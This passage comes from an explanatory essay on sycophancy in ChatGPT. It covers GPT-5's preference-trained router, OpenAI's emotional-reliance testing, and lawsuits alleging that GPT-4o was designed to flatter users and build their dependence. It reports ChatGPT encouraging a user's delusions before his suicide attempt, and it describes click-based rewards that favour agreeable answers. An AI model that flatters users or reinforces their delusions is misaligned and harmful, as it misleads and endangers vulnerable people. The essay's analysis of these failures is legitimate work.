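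OpenAI continued to learn from users after the update. In GPT-5, a component called a router decides which version of the model answers each message. OpenAI trains the router continuously on measured correctness and on users' behavior, such as which responses they prefer and when they switch models. If users prefer a more agreeable version's answers on some subjects, the router could learn to send messages on those subjects to that version, although the GPT-5 system card doesn't report that this has happened.

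Later tests focused more on emotional dependence. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced tests for emotional reliance. The company said that, with advice from more than 170 mental health experts, it had reduced unsatisfactory responses in sensitive conversations by 65–80%. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) describes tests in which simulated users have long conversations with the model about mental health and show signs of emotional reliance. Its safety section has no separate heading for sycophancy. Tests with long conversations are closer than single-reply tests to the conditions in which shaping could happen, but they check what the model writes, and a simulated user can't show whether a real person would have changed.

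In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure so far and that the new, safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that his message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users 5% by the end of the year. Altman had already decided that ChatGPT could be friendlier again, and customers can now choose its personality. This choice at least lets people decide beforehand how much warmth they want, while thumbs-up clicks only record how they felt about it afterwards.

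### What the lawsuits add

Several lawsuits allege that OpenAI intended GPT-4o to be sycophantic. In Tech Justice Law's *Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025), ChatGPT user Allan Brooks alleges that the company designed ChatGPT to be addictive and sycophantic, knowing that some users would suffer psychosis. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) calls sycophancy a design feature. On October 14, 2026, eight more states sued, mainly alleging that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety. They also cite some models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI works to manipulate users and build dependency (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026).

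These claims in the filings are allegations rather than court findings, and they go further than the argument about incentives requires. A reward based on clicks can produce a flattering model even if everyone at the company dislikes flattery. OpenAI's intent matters for its legal liability, but not for whether the training objective favored sycophancy.

The complaints also tend to treat different versions of GPT-4o as one. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) concerns a man with bipolar disorder who came to believe he was Jesus Christ and attempted suicide after ChatGPT encouraged his delusions. To show that GPT-4o's design was at fault, his lawyers quote OpenAI's admission that the model had become overly supportive but disingenuous. But OpenAI was describing the April update, and the conversations they quote took place in February and March. His case may still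 be strong, since Altman's remark about the last couple of updates implies that the sycophancy began before HH. But the thumbs reward that OpenAI added in April can't have caused the sycophancy in those conversations.

A separate investigation might produce better evidence. On June 12, 2026, a coalition of 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI. According to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026), they demanded records on sycophancy, user engagement and retention, and the company's models, and OpenAI said it was cooperating. If the company trained a version of HH without the thumbs reward, or kept the day-by-day results of its A/B test, those records could help show how much the clicks contributed and whether people's ratings changed as they used the model.
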